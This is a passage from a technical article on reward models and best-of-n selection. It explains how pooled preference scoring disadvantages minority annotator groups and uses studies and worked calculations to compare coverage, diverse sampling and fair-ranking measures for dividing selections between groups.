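Some developers leave contested pairs out of training instead. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people judged each pair of answers. The developers published the pairs with large disagreements but did not train reward models on them, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. These models still have to score answers to subjective prompts, without having learned from the clearest examples of disagreement.

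Later work has tried to improve the predictions. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a problem with learning means and standard deviations from comparisons alone. In the usual model, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

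Doubling every mean and standard deviation doesn't change the chance that one answer scores higher than another, so comparisons can't determine their scale. Fang and colleagues prove that two rough quality labels per answer are enough to determine it. If 84 per cent of people's scores for an answer are above 0 and 50 per cent are above 1, the mean must be 1 and the standard deviation about 1. If only 69 per cent are above 0 and 50 per cent are still above 1, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is about 2.

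Best-of-n doesn't need the missing scale, because doubling every score wouldn't change which candidate wins. But without the extra labels, the predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the spread added little information. With the labels, best-of-n selected better answers in a test with 500 prompts, especially when the researchers penalised answers with a large predicted spread. However, they judged the answers with another single-score reward model and took the quality labels from existing AI models, so the test can't show whether selection served people with unusual preferences any better.

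The reward model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) generates many possible scores for an answer instead of assuming that opinions form a single bell curve. The scores can form separate clusters if some people would love the answer and others would hate it. The model produced separate clusters for 37.6 per cent of answers whose human helpfulness ratings were within a point of each other, and for 63.2 per cent of those with both high and low ratings. It therefore detects some real disagreement, but also predicts a split for many answers that people rate alike.

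Wang and colleagues used these predictions in best-of-n by ranking candidates by μ − 0.4σ instead of μ, which raised accuracy on two benchmarks by less than half a percentage point. The penalty on σ could also work against people with strong preferences. Suppose everyone rates one answer 3, while half of people rate another answer 5 and the other half rate it 2. The second answer has the higher mean, 3.5, but its standard deviation is 1.5, so its score falls to 2.9 and the first answer wins. The people who dislike the second answer avoid it, but the other half lose their favourite, as in the earlier example of the medium-length summaries.

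Reasoning before scoring may not help reward models predict disagreement among annotators. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found that models predicted it less well when they used the kind of reasoning learned from tasks with checkable answers.

### When a group considers the winner unsafe

Some dissenting judgements do not express a preference that developers should protect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotations range from stable preferences to responses with no preference behind them, and that researchers lack tools to tell where a given annotation falls in that range.

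Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used a dataset of posts that annotators had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, highlighting the words that justified their labels. On posts that split annotators between hateful and offensive, 73 per cent of the pairs who chose different labels had highlighted substantially overlapping words. They had apparently noticed the same language but disagreed about whether it was hateful or offensive. The study tested text classifiers, not reward models, but again, training on the proportion of annotators who chose each label did no better on disputed posts than training on the majority's choice.

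Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to separate mistakes from differences in values. They used a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of a chatbot's responses in the same 350 conversations. For each person, they fitted simple rules that predict an "unsafe" label from what the conversation contains, such as a false claim by the user followed by a change of subject by the chatbot.

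Some of the rules exposed mistakes by annotators who had labelled conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although their task was to judge the chatbot. Other rules reflected instructions that didn't specify whether changing the subject was a safe way to handle a harmful remark.

Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority view within each demographic group and compared them with rules fitted to the overall majority view. Most groups had their own rules that identified conversations the group judged unsafe but the overall majority judged safe. The groups also differed from one another. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly, then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to judge this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that age or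 any other demographic trait caused such differences.

This study examined labels and did not test which answers a reward model trained on them would select in best-of-n. But it points to a more serious loss than the one in the Malaysian study. If developers trained a safety reward model on the majority's labels, the winning answer could be one that a group considers harmful, rather than its second choice.

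Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding each underrepresented group's rules to the majority's, so that the system flags a response if any group would. The added rules can only make a response count as less safe, so they would help groups that find the majority too permissive, but not those that think it labels too many harmless answers as unsafe.

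## When the minority's preferred answer is not among the candidates

In the examples so far, the minority's preferred answer was usually among the candidates but lost. Sometimes the base model doesn't write it. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about giving themselves time to heal. If all the candidates are secular, best-of-n returns a secular reply, whatever the reward model has learned about religious users.

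The minority's preferred answer can also be missing from the comparisons that train the reward model. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if raters only compare answers that leave out what a minority supports, their choices can't show that anyone wanted something else.

### What 15,000 people chose

Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta measured the gap in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026, first released in 2025). They surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "Who were the Normans?", and chose one of four short answers to each.

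For 70 per cent of the prompts, the answers differed along one of two value dimensions. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified these as the main dimensions of variation in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which put reason and individual choice first. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as diversity and a say in decisions. Of the four answers to each of these prompts, two leaned towards opposite ends of the dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

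The researchers scored each choice 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. These averages spread widely around the middle in all five countries. The countries differed little from one another, so most of the disagreement was between people in the same country.

Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answer the same prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced one. In English, nearly every model's answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

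The researchers found that the models' English answers matched only 41 per cent of human preference scores. To get this figure, they took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59 per cent don't necessarily dislike what chatbots write. Participants picked Llama's default answer 61 per cent of the time in the United States, about half the time in Italy and France, 45 per cent in Brazil and 35 per cent in India. Choosing at random would have given 25 per cent. The main analysis leaves those choices out because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other answers, which gave that side two of the four options. This is a sensible way to measure values, but it removes the cases in which people liked what the model wrote. When the researchers included these choices, people's scores moved towards self-expression,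 but a significant share in every country still leaned towards survival values.

Each person's score also rests on few choices. If the two dimensions were equally common, a participant saw about seven prompts for each, and an American would have had about three left after the exclusions. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers would average 0.5, give or take 0.24, and could easily seem to hold strong views. The models' scores are steadier because each averages over all the relevant prompts. This probably explains part of why people's scores are so much more scattered than the models', but not why the models' scores cluster on one side.

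### Coverage, and how to raise it

For best-of-n, the most useful measure in the study is coverage, the chance that a set of n candidates includes at least one answer of a given kind. If $s(x)$ is the chance that a single answer to prompt $x$ is of that kind, and the model writes each answer independently, then

$$\text{coverage}(n) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-s(x))^n\big]$$

where the average is over prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured coverage at n = 4, since annotators rarely see more than four answers at once. They compared ordinary sampling with a single request for four answers that represent diverse values.

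| Kind of answer | Ordinary sampling | One request for four diverse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

The figures are averages across models. The request didn't mention religion, security or either dimension, so the models evidently could write these answers but rarely did so by default.

Zhang and colleagues call the second method *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. With ordinary sampling, the model generates each answer independently, so it can give its most likely reply four times. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) explains that when the model lists several answers in one pass, each answer depends on the ones before it.

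One test prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" With ordinary sampling, all four of GPT-4o's answers began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it was asked for diverse values, one answer suggested working on the task for five minutes, and another said that life isn't all about productivity. Qwen2.5-72B was also asked for diverse answers, but all four of its answers encouraged the chat.

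Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably increase coverage of the four values. It did help in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026), which measured coverage differently, as the share of human-written responses that had a model response close to them in meaning. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage across five open models from 21 to 50 per cent for thinking of unusual uses for an object, and from 40 to 53 per cent for Harry Potter fan fiction. A second group of people of the same size covered 89 per cent in both tasks. The models fell furthest behind on the least typical human responses, and pooling output from more models brought diminishing gains. Greater randomness can therefore make a model's ideas more varied without widening the range of values it expresses.

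Asking for variety isn't a general remedy either. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) tested a strategy in which each attempt takes the earlier ones into account. Across five tasks, including molecule design, the strategy did not reliably increase useful coverage.

The GPT-4o judge's errors add uncertainty. On the answers shown to participants, it was right 80 to 84 per cent of the time about traditional and secular-rational values, and 88 to 91 per cent of the time about survival and self-expression. Errors matter most when counting rare answers. If the judge mislabelled 4 per cent of secular answers as traditional, those mistakes alone would produce 15 per cent coverage at n = 4. True coverage under ordinary sampling could therefore be lower than reported, though the judge may also have missed some traditional answers. The same error rate would be too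 low to explain the rise to 60 per cent.

### Learning from more varied comparisons

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether more varied candidates help a model learn a preference. They took about 5,500 training prompts from PRISM, the dataset Elle used in the audit of reward models, and prepared three versions with up to four answers per prompt. One had ordinary samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, another had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the last had negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. A GPT-4o judge served as the annotator and always chose the answer closest to one particular value. They then trained two Llama models on these choices and used the judge to compare their answers with those of the untrained models.

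The table gives the smaller model's win rates after DPO, which trains directly on the comparisons.

| Value the judge favoured | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, diverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

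Across four training methods, two models and four values, the diverse answers gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 cases. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values by showing it ten examples in the prompt. Using 21 models instead of one helped much less than asking one model for variety, because the 21 models tended to write the same kinds of answer.

Results improve for secular-rational values, even though models already lean that way, because a judge can show a preference for secular answers only when there is a traditional one to reject. If all four candidates are secular, the judge has to choose on some other basis, such as small differences in wording, so its choice is little evidence of its values.

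The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so its mistakes matter less in these tests, which measured whether a model could learn the judge's preference, right or wrong. A more important limit is that every training run had a single, perfectly consistent annotator. The tests show that varied candidates make a preference learnable, but not what happens when a majority with the opposite preference supplies most of the comparisons. Two broad dimensions also can't represent everything people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the benefits of diverse sampling is weaker than their evidence that ordinary sampling fails.

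They used the method to build *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators first chose among three diverse answers and a default one, then among four diverse answers later in the conversation. The dataset records who made each comparison, and at least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion splits on a single question. The team had trouble recruiting people with less education, partly because every annotator needed some English.

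An outside test of Community Alignment had mixed results. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained Llama on the dataset and measured how closely its answers matched a country's values in an international survey of managers. The match improved moderately for India but not for Brazil. This was a hard test, because the Meta survey had found little difference between countries on everyday prompts. Training can also lose differences that are present in the data. When Agarwal and colleagues trained separate models for five countries on their own synthetic comparisons, based on a survey of values, the models kept only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries, or 30 per cent with a simpler training method.

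### What a larger candidate set could do

Developers could also raise coverage by drawing more ordinary samples. If every prompt were alike, 15 per cent coverage at n = 4 would mean that each sample had a chance of

$$s = 1 - 0.85^{1/4} \approx 0.04$$

of being traditional. Coverage at any n would then be $1 - 0.85^{n/4}$, which is 48 per cent at n = 16 and 93 per cent at n = 64.

However, the chance of getting the minority's preferred answer varies by prompt. A model might write a traditional reply to a question about grief fairly often, and almost never write one to a question about productivity. Extra samples add little for prompts that already have good coverage, and nothing for prompts for which the model never writes such an answer. All four patterns in the table give 15 per cent coverage at n = 4.

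| Chance that one sample is traditional | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every prompt | 15% | 48% | 93% |
| Zero for half of prompts, equal for the rest | 15% | 38% | 50% |
| Below 1% for two-thirds of prompts, higher for the rest | 15% | 25% | 34% |
| Certain for 15% of prompts, zero for the rest | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The third row assumes that the chances follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 1.4. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why average coverage grows slowly under this kind of distribution. The chance of missing falls exponentially for each prompt, but many very hard prompts slow the growth of the average.

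An inequality in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that the first and last rows are the extremes. Coverage of 15 per cent at n = 4 is compatible with anything from 15 to 48 per cent at n = 16, and from 15 to 93 per cent at n = 64. Singh and Singh also prove that testing more prompts with four samples each generally can't determine where in these ranges coverage falls, so more samples per prompt are needed. The Meta team drew 20 answers to each prompt from every model, enough to estimate coverage at n = 16 directly.

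### A candidate can be present and still lose

A larger candidate set is more likely to include the minority's preferred answer, but it also brings in more rivals. As the worked example showed, an answer type with lower pooled scores loses more often as n grows. To see both effects together, suppose the base model writes a traditional answer to any prompt 4 per cent of the time. As before, let the pooled scores of each type spread evenly over a range one point wide, with the traditional range d points lower. The chance that a traditional answer wins is

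$$P(\text{traditional wins}) = s\,\big(1-(1-s)d\big)^n + (1-s)(sd)^n$$

The table uses a gap of d = 0.2, so the two ranges overlap by four-fifths.

| n | A traditional answer is present | A traditional answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | 15% | 1.7% |
| 16 | 48% | 0.13% |
| 64 | 93% | less than 0.00001% |

At n = 16, nearly half of the candidate sets include a traditional answer, but the user gets one only about once in 760 prompts. Someone who wants traditional answers would do better with no selection, which would return one 4 per cent of the time. If there were no gap between the ranges, the traditional share would stay at that level for every n. A scorer that always ranked traditional answers highest would select one whenever the set included one, so coverage, the share of sets that include a traditional answer, is the most any selection method could achieve.

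Asking for diverse answers raises coverage but doesn't change how the pooled reward model ranks them, and it can even make the minority's preferred answer less likely to win. In the original example, the base model writes blunt and tactful answers equally often, and every blunt answer scores higher. With four independent candidates, a tactful answer wins only when all four are tactful, which happens one time in 16. It never wins in a deliberately mixed set, because that set always contains a blunt answer.

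In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) measured a similar gap in mathematics between how often a correct answer is present and how often it is selected. A small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems. At least one attempt was correct for 88 per cent of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45 per cent. They selected by counting answers, not with a reward model, but they note that best-of-n is also limited by how well its scorer ranks the candidates. When the most common answer is wrong, drawing more attempts makes the right answer more likely to be present but less likely to win the vote.

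Varied candidates do not stop larger groups from dominating training. *MixDPO* (2026) reports that a small Llama model trained with ordinary DPO on Community Alignment tended to favor annotators' chosen answers less strongly for education groups that supplied fewer comparisons. The same was true when the model was trained on PRISM.

Serving a minority therefore requires diverse candidates, but diversity alone is not enough. It matters even when a vote replaces the pooled score. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which proposes such a voting system, warns that language models tend to write clusters of similar answers and that this can split the votes of people who want much the same thing.

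## Measuring each group's share of selections with tools from fair ranking

To know how badly a minority fares under best-of-n, a developer has to measure how often the selected answer is the one the minority prefers, and decide how often it should be. Researchers in a field called fair ranking have studied similar questions for search engines and job sites since about 2018. They start from the fact that people mostly look at the top of a list, so a small difference in score can produce a large difference in attention. Best-of-n is the extreme case, because the user sees only the top answer.

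### Attention in a ranked list

In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) give each position $j$ in a list a weight $v_j$, the share of users who look at it. A common choice is $1/\log_2(1+j)$, which gives first place a weight of 1, second place 0.63 and sixth place 0.36. In their main example, an employer searches a job site for a software engineer and gets six applicants. Each applicant has a relevance score, the share of employers making this search who consider the applicant relevant. The three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75.

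Sorting by relevance puts the men in the first three places and the women in the last three. The average exposure of each group is then

$$\text{men: } \frac{1+0.63+0.50}{3} \approx 0.71, \qquad \text{women: } \frac{0.43+0.39+0.36}{3} \approx 0.39$$

The women are only 0.03 less relevant on average, but they get 45 per cent less exposure. (Singh and Joachims put the gap at 30 per cent, which is close to the absolute difference in exposure, 0.32.) If the site showed only the top applicant, as best-of-n shows only the top answer, first place would have a weight of 1 and every other place a weight of 0, so the women would get no exposure.

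Every fixed order leaves someone in last place, so Singh and Joachims let the system choose at random among several orders. They describe such a lottery with a table of probabilities, $P$, in which $P_{i,j}$ is the chance that item $i$ appears in position $j$. Each row adds up to 1 because every item appears somewhere, and each column adds up to 1 because every position holds one item. Mathematicians call this a doubly stochastic matrix, and a theorem named after Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann guarantees that some lottery over ordinary rankings produces any such table. The exposure of item $i$ and the usefulness of the list are

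$$\text{Exposure}(i) = \sum_j P_{i,j}\,v_j, \qquad U = \sum_i\sum_j u_i\,P_{i,j}\,v_j$$

where $u_i$ is the item's relevance. An algorithm then finds the most useful table that meets a fairness constraint. When only first place counts, all that matters is the table's first column, which holds each applicant's chance of being the one shown. Singh and Joachims define three constraints, which would give the women the following shares of first places.

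| Constraint | What has to be equal for both groups | Women's share of first places |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Average exposure | 50% |
| Disparate treatment | Average exposure divided by average relevance | 49% |
| Disparate impact | Average click rate divided by average relevance | 50% |

The last row assumes that the site always shows either the most relevant man or the most relevant woman. The click rate is exposure multiplied by relevance, so dividing it by relevance leaves roughly the exposure, and the result is almost the same as demographic parity.

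The constraints differ more when the groups' relevance scores are further apart. Singh and Joachims also consider women with relevance scores of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 and men with scores of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80. Demographic parity would still give the women half of the first places, while the disparate treatment constraint would give them 2.4 per cent.

When only one item is shown, the others get no exposure in that decision, but over many decisions a lottery can divide the selections between groups in any proportion, as long as each group has a candidate. With six visible places and two groups of three, however, a ranking can give one group at most 1.8 times the other's average exposure. If one group were three times as relevant as the other, no lottery over these rankings could satisfy the disparate treatment constraint.

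*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) applies similar constraints to the reward model itself. One version requires the model to give about the same average probability to the answers that each group chose. Best-of-n selection can still favor one group heavily under this constraint. On a contested pair, probabilities of 0.51 for the majority's answer and 0.49 for the minority's would count as nearly equal, but best-of-n would choose the majority's answer every time it selected between the two.

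### Adding up attention over many rankings

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, measure fairness over a series of rankings. If $a_i^l$ is the attention that item $i$ gets in ranking $l$, and $r_i^l$ is its relevance there, a fair series gives every item the same ratio of total attention to total relevance. With both quantities on the same scale, the unfairness of $m$ rankings is

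$$\text{unfairness} = \sum_i \left|\sum_{l=1}^m a_i^l - \sum_{l=1}^m r_i^l\right|$$

Suppose two answers have relevance 0.52 and 0.48 in each of 100 rankings, and only the top answer gets any attention. If the more relevant answer always ranks first, it gets 100 units of attention for 52 units of relevance, while the other gets none for its 48. The unfairness is 48 + 48 = 96. If the more relevant answer ranks first 52 times and the other 48 times, the unfairness is zero, which no single ranking could achieve.

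A total over different searches can hide a problem, because an item might make up for missing attention in searches that it suits badly. For this reason, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, measure each query separately. They average the attention each item gets when the system answers the same query many times, and call the result its expected exposure, $\epsilon$. Their principle is that equally relevant items should have equal expected exposure. The measure of failure is the squared distance from a target, $\epsilon^*$:

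$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon^*\|^2 = \|\epsilon\|^2 - 2\,\epsilon^{\top}\epsilon^* + \|\epsilon^*\|^2$$

The first term grows as attention concentrates on a few items. The second improves the system's score when items with high targets get more attention, and the third is the same for every system. If $m$ answers are equally relevant and only first place counts, each has a target of $1/m$.

### From items to people

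These formulas protect the items being ranked, such as job applicants, who lose the chance of a job if they are ranked at the bottom. A discarded chatbot answer loses nothing, and it has no author who wants it to be read. Singh and Joachims themselves say that the books in a library need not have strong rights when someone is trying to find one, and candidate answers are more like those books than like job applicants.

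People who preferred a discarded answer can be worse off when it is discarded. Diaz and colleagues briefly note that if a system systematically favours the results one group of users prefers, other groups get worse service. To use the exposure formulas for best-of-n, we can count a selection towards a group whenever the selected answer is the one that group prefers. The claim to a share of selections then belongs to the group's members.

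Theorists of *perpetual voting*, in which the same people make a long series of decisions together, already give the claim to people. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, use the example of colleagues who regularly agree on a meeting time, where it would be unacceptable for the same person to compromise every time. They define a voter's satisfaction as the number of past decisions whose outcome the voter approved:

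$$\text{sat}(v) = \big|\{\,i \le k : w_i \in A_i(v)\,\}\big|$$

Here $w_i$ is the winner of decision $i$, $A_i(v)$ is the set of options that voter $v$ approved, and $k$ is the number of decisions so far.

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) apply the idea to AI systems in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*. Any one decision may please only some of the people it affects, but a series of decisions can reflect different people's values at different times. They suggest that perhaps the simplest standard is to satisfy each person a fair fraction of the time. They relate this to an existing definition of a pluralistic language model, under which a group with 30 per cent of the population should prefer about 30 per cent of the model's responses when it answers the same prompt repeatedly.

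It also matters who receives each answer. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, describe a job site that shows each person one job at a time. All the jobs suit everyone, but men see only the high-paying ones and women see only the low-paying ones. Every job gets its fair share of views overall, so a measure that looks only at the jobs finds nothing wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore compare groups of users with groups of items:

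$$\text{GG-F} = \frac{1}{MK}\sum_{D}\sum_{U}\big(p(D \mid U)-p^*(D \mid U)\big)^2$$

where $p(D \mid U)$ is the average exposure of the items in group $D$ to the users in group $U$, $p^*$ is its target, and the sums cover all $M$ groups of items and all $K$ groups of users. A score of zero is perfect.

Suppose 70 users want a blunt answer (A), 30 want a tactful one (B), and the candidate set contains one of each. If the target is for everyone to get the type they want, GG-F gives these results.

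| Who gets which answer | A and B answers shown | GG-F |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 100 and 0 | 0.50 |
| Everyone has a 30% chance of B | 70 and 30, on average | 0.29 |
| Thirty majority users get B, everyone else gets A | 70 and 30 | 0.59 |
| Everyone gets the type they want | 70 and 30 | 0 |

The last three rows have the same totals, but in the third row no one in the minority gets a B, which is worse by this measure than always showing A. Only a system with information about each user's preferences could achieve the result in the last row. GG-F also gives both groups equal weight despite their different sizes, so a system that gave everyone a 50 per cent chance of B would score 0.25, slightly better than one that matched the groups' proportions.

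### A hundred prompts

Suppose two groups make up 70 and 30 per cent of a chatbot's users, and both ask the same 100 prompts. On 60 of the prompts they prefer the same candidate, and best-of-n selects it. The other 40 are contested, and the pooled reward model always scores the majority's preferred candidate higher. The majority then gets its preferred answer on all 100 prompts and the minority on 60. The overall average is

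$$0.7 \times 100\% + 0.3 \times 60\% = 88\%$$

This result looks good even though the minority lost every time the groups disagreed. *APPA* (2026), which proposes a way to train models on several groups' preferences, similarly warns that averaging rewards can hide a system's failure to serve some groups. Its method gives more weight to groups the model has served poorly so far. It also reports a fairness index that equals 1 when every group gets the same reward. Such an index would reveal the gap here, but would also give a perfect score to a system that served every group equally badly.

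If a group's fair share of contested prompts is proportional to its size, the majority's target is 28 of the 40 and the minority's is 12. The actual result is 40–0. The squared distance for each contested prompt is

$$(1-0.7)^2 + (0-0.3)^2 = 0.18$$

Averaging over all 100 prompts, with the uncontested ones counting as zero, would reduce this to 0.072. Lackner and Maly discuss a rule that gives a reason to leave the uncontested prompts out. Under *independence of uncontroversial decisions*, unanimous decisions should not affect the outcome of any others, because otherwise someone could manipulate the process by adding easy decisions. A developer could manipulate an average in the same way. Adding 100 prompts on which everyone agrees would raise the overall figure from 88 to 94 per cent without giving the minority any more wins on contested prompts.

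The 88 per cent average also doesn't show whether the same people keep losing. If a different, randomly chosen 30 per cent of users lost on each contested prompt, the average would still be 88 per cent and the squared distance 0.18, but nearly everyone would get their preferred answer on between 80 and 96 of the prompts. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of each person's satisfaction over time, which would also show how long people wait for a win. Lackner and Maly call a long run of losses a *dry spell*, and twelve wins after 28 straight losses are a worse experience than twelve wins spread evenly.

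The squared distance has a flaw of its own, because it is small for small groups. When a minority with share $w$ never gets its preferred answer on contested prompts, the distance from a proportional target is $2w^2$. This is 0.18 for a minority of 30 per cent, 0.02 for one of 10 per cent and 0.0002 for one of 1 per cent, so the smallest groups appear to suffer least. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, avoid this by using a ratio. They require that

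$$\frac{\pi(y_k)}{w_k} \ge \alpha$$

for every group $k$, where $w_k$ is the group's share of the population, $\pi(y_k)$ is the chance that the system selects its favourite answer, and α is a number between 0 and 1. A group that never wins has a ratio of zero, whatever its size. Kim and colleagues prove that neither the Borda count nor maximal lotteries can guarantee any positive α.

Developers also have to decide whether to measure each prompt separately or add up the results across prompts. If a system always selects the majority's answer on 28 of the contested prompts and the minority's on the other 12, the totals match the target. But measured separately, the distance is 0.18 for each of the 28 prompts and 0.98 for each of the 12, which averages 0.42. That is worse than the 0.18 for a system that never selects the minority's answer. The distance can be zero on every prompt only if the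 system's answer varies when the same prompt comes up again. Totals are more informative about people who ask many different questions, but they could look fair even if the minority won only on trivial prompts.

Repeated runs are necessary because the candidates vary from one run to the next. The result also depends on n, as the original worked example with blunt and tactful answers shows.

| n | Share of selections for B | Squared distance from the 70–30 target |
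|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.005 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.0015% | 0.18 |

The nearly perfect score at n = 2 is a coincidence. As n grows, B's share falls from 50 per cent towards zero, and it happens to be close to 30 per cent at n = 2. A developer who tested only n = 2 might wrongly conclude that the reward model treats the two groups proportionally.

These measures also miss answers that the base model never writes. If all the candidates are secular, a religious user may well prefer the same one as everyone else, so the prompt counts as uncontested. A base model with a narrower range of answers can therefore appear fairer. A developer can check for this by reporting coverage alongside the shares of selections.

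### Which target to use

The distance for pooled selection depends heavily on the standard of fairness.

| Standard | Target for 40 contested prompts | Squared distance of pooled selection |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 40–0 | 0 |
| Proportional to group size | 28–12 | 0.18 |
| Halfway between proportional and equal | 24–16 | 0.32 |
| Equal for each group | 20–20 | 0.50 |

Research on perpetual voting supports the proportional target. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes friends who choose a restaurant together every week. A simple majority vote would always choose the pizza place, while a fairer method chooses it five times out of eight and the curry place three times. The general principle is *simple proportionality*: when preferences stay the same and everyone approves only one option, each option should win in proportion to its number of supporters.

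A second argument starts from the *Nash welfare*, the product of everyone's satisfaction, which Klassen and colleagues use in a restaurant example of their own. The product is zero if anyone gets nothing, so it strongly favours including everyone. With 100 users and $x$ contested prompts going to the majority, the Nash welfare is

$$x^{70}\,(40-x)^{30}$$

which is highest at $x = 28$. This is the proportional target, although nothing in the formula mentions proportionality. But the argument works only if we leave out the uncontested prompts. If everyone's satisfaction includes the 60 prompts on which the groups agree, the product becomes $(60+x)^{70}(100-x)^{30}$, which is highest when the majority wins all 40. Someone who already gets 60 good answers is no longer close to having nothing, so the formula gives less protection.

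Equal shares are harder to justify, because they depend on how we divide people into groups. If we split the 30 per cent into two groups of 15 per cent with the same preferences, an equal division among three groups gives their preferred answer two-thirds of the contested prompts. A proportional division still gives it 12 out of 40. Biega and colleagues do defend equal attention when the items don't answer a query, such as a list of election candidates on an information website, and when someone suspects that a ranking is biased but can't confidently correct it. The second situation could apply to a pooled reward model with unknown annotators.

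The halfway target follows a compromise from TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. One of its 2022 tasks was to help Wikipedia editors find articles to improve, while giving fair exposure to articles about different places and genders. Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track*, explain that a target based on the existing articles would reward systems for reproducing Wikipedia's biases, while equal exposure would ignore real differences in how relevant the groups' articles are to a topic. Nobody knew what the distribution would be without bias, so the organisers took the mix of groups among the relevant articles and averaged it with the distribution of the world's population for location, and with equality for gender. The compromise is a judgement call, but it is explicit, so others can dispute it.

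Later work with the TREC data suggests that better ranking models alone don't bring exposure closer to such a target. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) tested six models that rerank search results, including three that reason before ranking. The relevance of the top ten results varied widely, but the fairness score, which is 1 for a perfect match with the target, stayed between about 0.33 and 0.35. This may be partly because the target covers millions of combinations of attributes, so no ten results could come close to it. The models also ranked encyclopedia articles, not answers that different users prefer, so the result is only indirect evidence about best-of-n.

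A proportional target also depends on which population it represents. The 70 and 30 per cent might describe the annotators, the users or the public, whose proportions can differ. Wu and Bodhwani recommend stating whose judgements define success, which they call the *human reference*. If the minority makes up 30 per cent of annotators but 45 per cent of users, the target based on users is 22–18, and pooled selection's squared distance from the target rises from 0.18 to 0.41.

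Even with an agreed population, pooled comparisons may not reveal the target. With two answers and consistent choices, the share of comparisons that B wins is the share of people who prefer it. Kim and colleagues prove that with more answers, comparisons may not determine how many people like each one best, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and A's proportional target is 50 per cent because it is the favourite of half the people. If half instead ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every pair still splits 50–50, but A's target is zero because it is nobody's favourite. To set the target exactly, developers would need to ask people for their favourite answer or record who made each comparison.

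Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their standard counts only first choices. If a group likes the winning answer almost as much as its own favourite, the standard still doesn't count that answer for the group. The Malaysian study found that people often accept several answers to the same prompt. Counting all acceptable answers, as Lackner and Maly do, would make fewer prompts contested.

### When merit is the pooled score

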